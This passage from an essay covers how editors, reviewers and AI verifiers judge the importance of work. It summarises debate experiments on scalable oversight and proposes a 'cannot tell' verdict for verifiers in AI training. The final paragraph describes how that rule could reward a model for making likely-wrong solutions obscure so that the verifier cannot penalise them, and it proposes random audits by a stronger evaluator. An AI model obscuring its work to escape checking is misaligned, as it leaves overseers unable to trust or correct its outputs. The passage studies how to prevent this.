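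*LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) uses a different source of training data, records of which journals published which work. It reports that leading AI models scored near chance when given only written criteria, so publication records may help a lot. But a model trained this way would learn the editors' mistakes along with their good judgments, and could repeat those mistakes on far more work than any editor reads.

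### Explanation and debate

An evaluator who misses a merit may recognise it when someone points it out, as the grandmasters did after studying AlphaZero's calculations. A written explanation takes little effort to produce, but its author may exaggerate. In a debate, two AI models argue for opposing answers before a less informed judge, so each has an incentive to expose the other's mistakes.

Khan and colleagues tested debate in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). The debaters could read a story and quote from it, while the judges had to answer questions about the story without reading it. Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 60% to 88% and that of AI judges from 48% to 76%.

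*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton and colleagues, 2024) used a wider range of tasks, including mathematics and programming. AI judges did better with a debate than with a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. They also did clearly better with a debate than alone when the debaters had a text that the judges couldn't see, but on other tasks the results of this comparison were mixed.

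Neither experiment measured importance, because every question had a known right answer. The results still suggest that debate might help a referee who doesn't know a neighbouring field, since that referee is in a similar position to a judge who hasn't read the story. One model could name a problem in that field that a new method would solve, and the other could reply that the field already has a better method. The referee could check both claims. But neither model can cite evidence of a use that nobody has found yet, so debate about importance may reward whichever one describes the more appealing future.

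Researchers could test this by having models debate which of two new software tools would save programmers more time. After the judge chose, programmers would use both tools for a month. This would measure a modest kind of importance without waiting for citations.

### Separate scores and "cannot tell"

Scoring correctness and importance separately makes a second look cheaper. In the opening example, suppose separate scoring identifies 2,000 of the 10,000 low-rated items as correct, including all 10 important ones. A second look at only these 2,000 would find the same 8 important items but wrongly flag only about 100 others. At the same prices, each important item found would cost about $7,000 instead of $33,000.

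This saving disappears if the institution keeps only an overall score. Under an older NIH procedure that Carson and colleagues describe, reviewers scored five criteria and then gave an overall score, and the average overall score largely determined funding. Separate scores also don't give evaluators new knowledge, as GPT-4o's uninformative significance scores for finance papers suggest.

Evaluators who can't tell whether work is important could say so instead of giving it a low or middling score. An editor could then send the paper to someone who knows more. This requires another review and takes longer, and some evaluators might choose "cannot tell" to avoid difficult decisions. The option also helps only when evaluators realize that they can't judge the work's importance. For example, a right-handed person who doesn't see what a list of left-handers' troubles has in common may feel sure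 that the troubles are unrelated.

In AI training, letting a verifier answer "cannot tell" can keep a correct but unfamiliar solution from receiving the same penalty as a wrong one. If the verifier in the earlier GRPO example gives that answer for the unfamiliar solution and the developer leaves the solution out of the group, the five conventional solutions each get an advantage of +0.63 and the two wrong ones get −1.58. Training then does not directly make the unfamiliar solution more or less likely.

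But this rule gives the model an incentive to be obscure when it is likely to be wrong, because a wrong solution gets −1.58 if the verifier can follow it and no penalty otherwise. A developer could discourage this by sending a random sample of the "cannot tell" cases to a stronger evaluator and training on those scores. The sample has to be large enough to remove this incentive, and the stronger evaluator has to be able to tell an unfamiliar method from nonsense.
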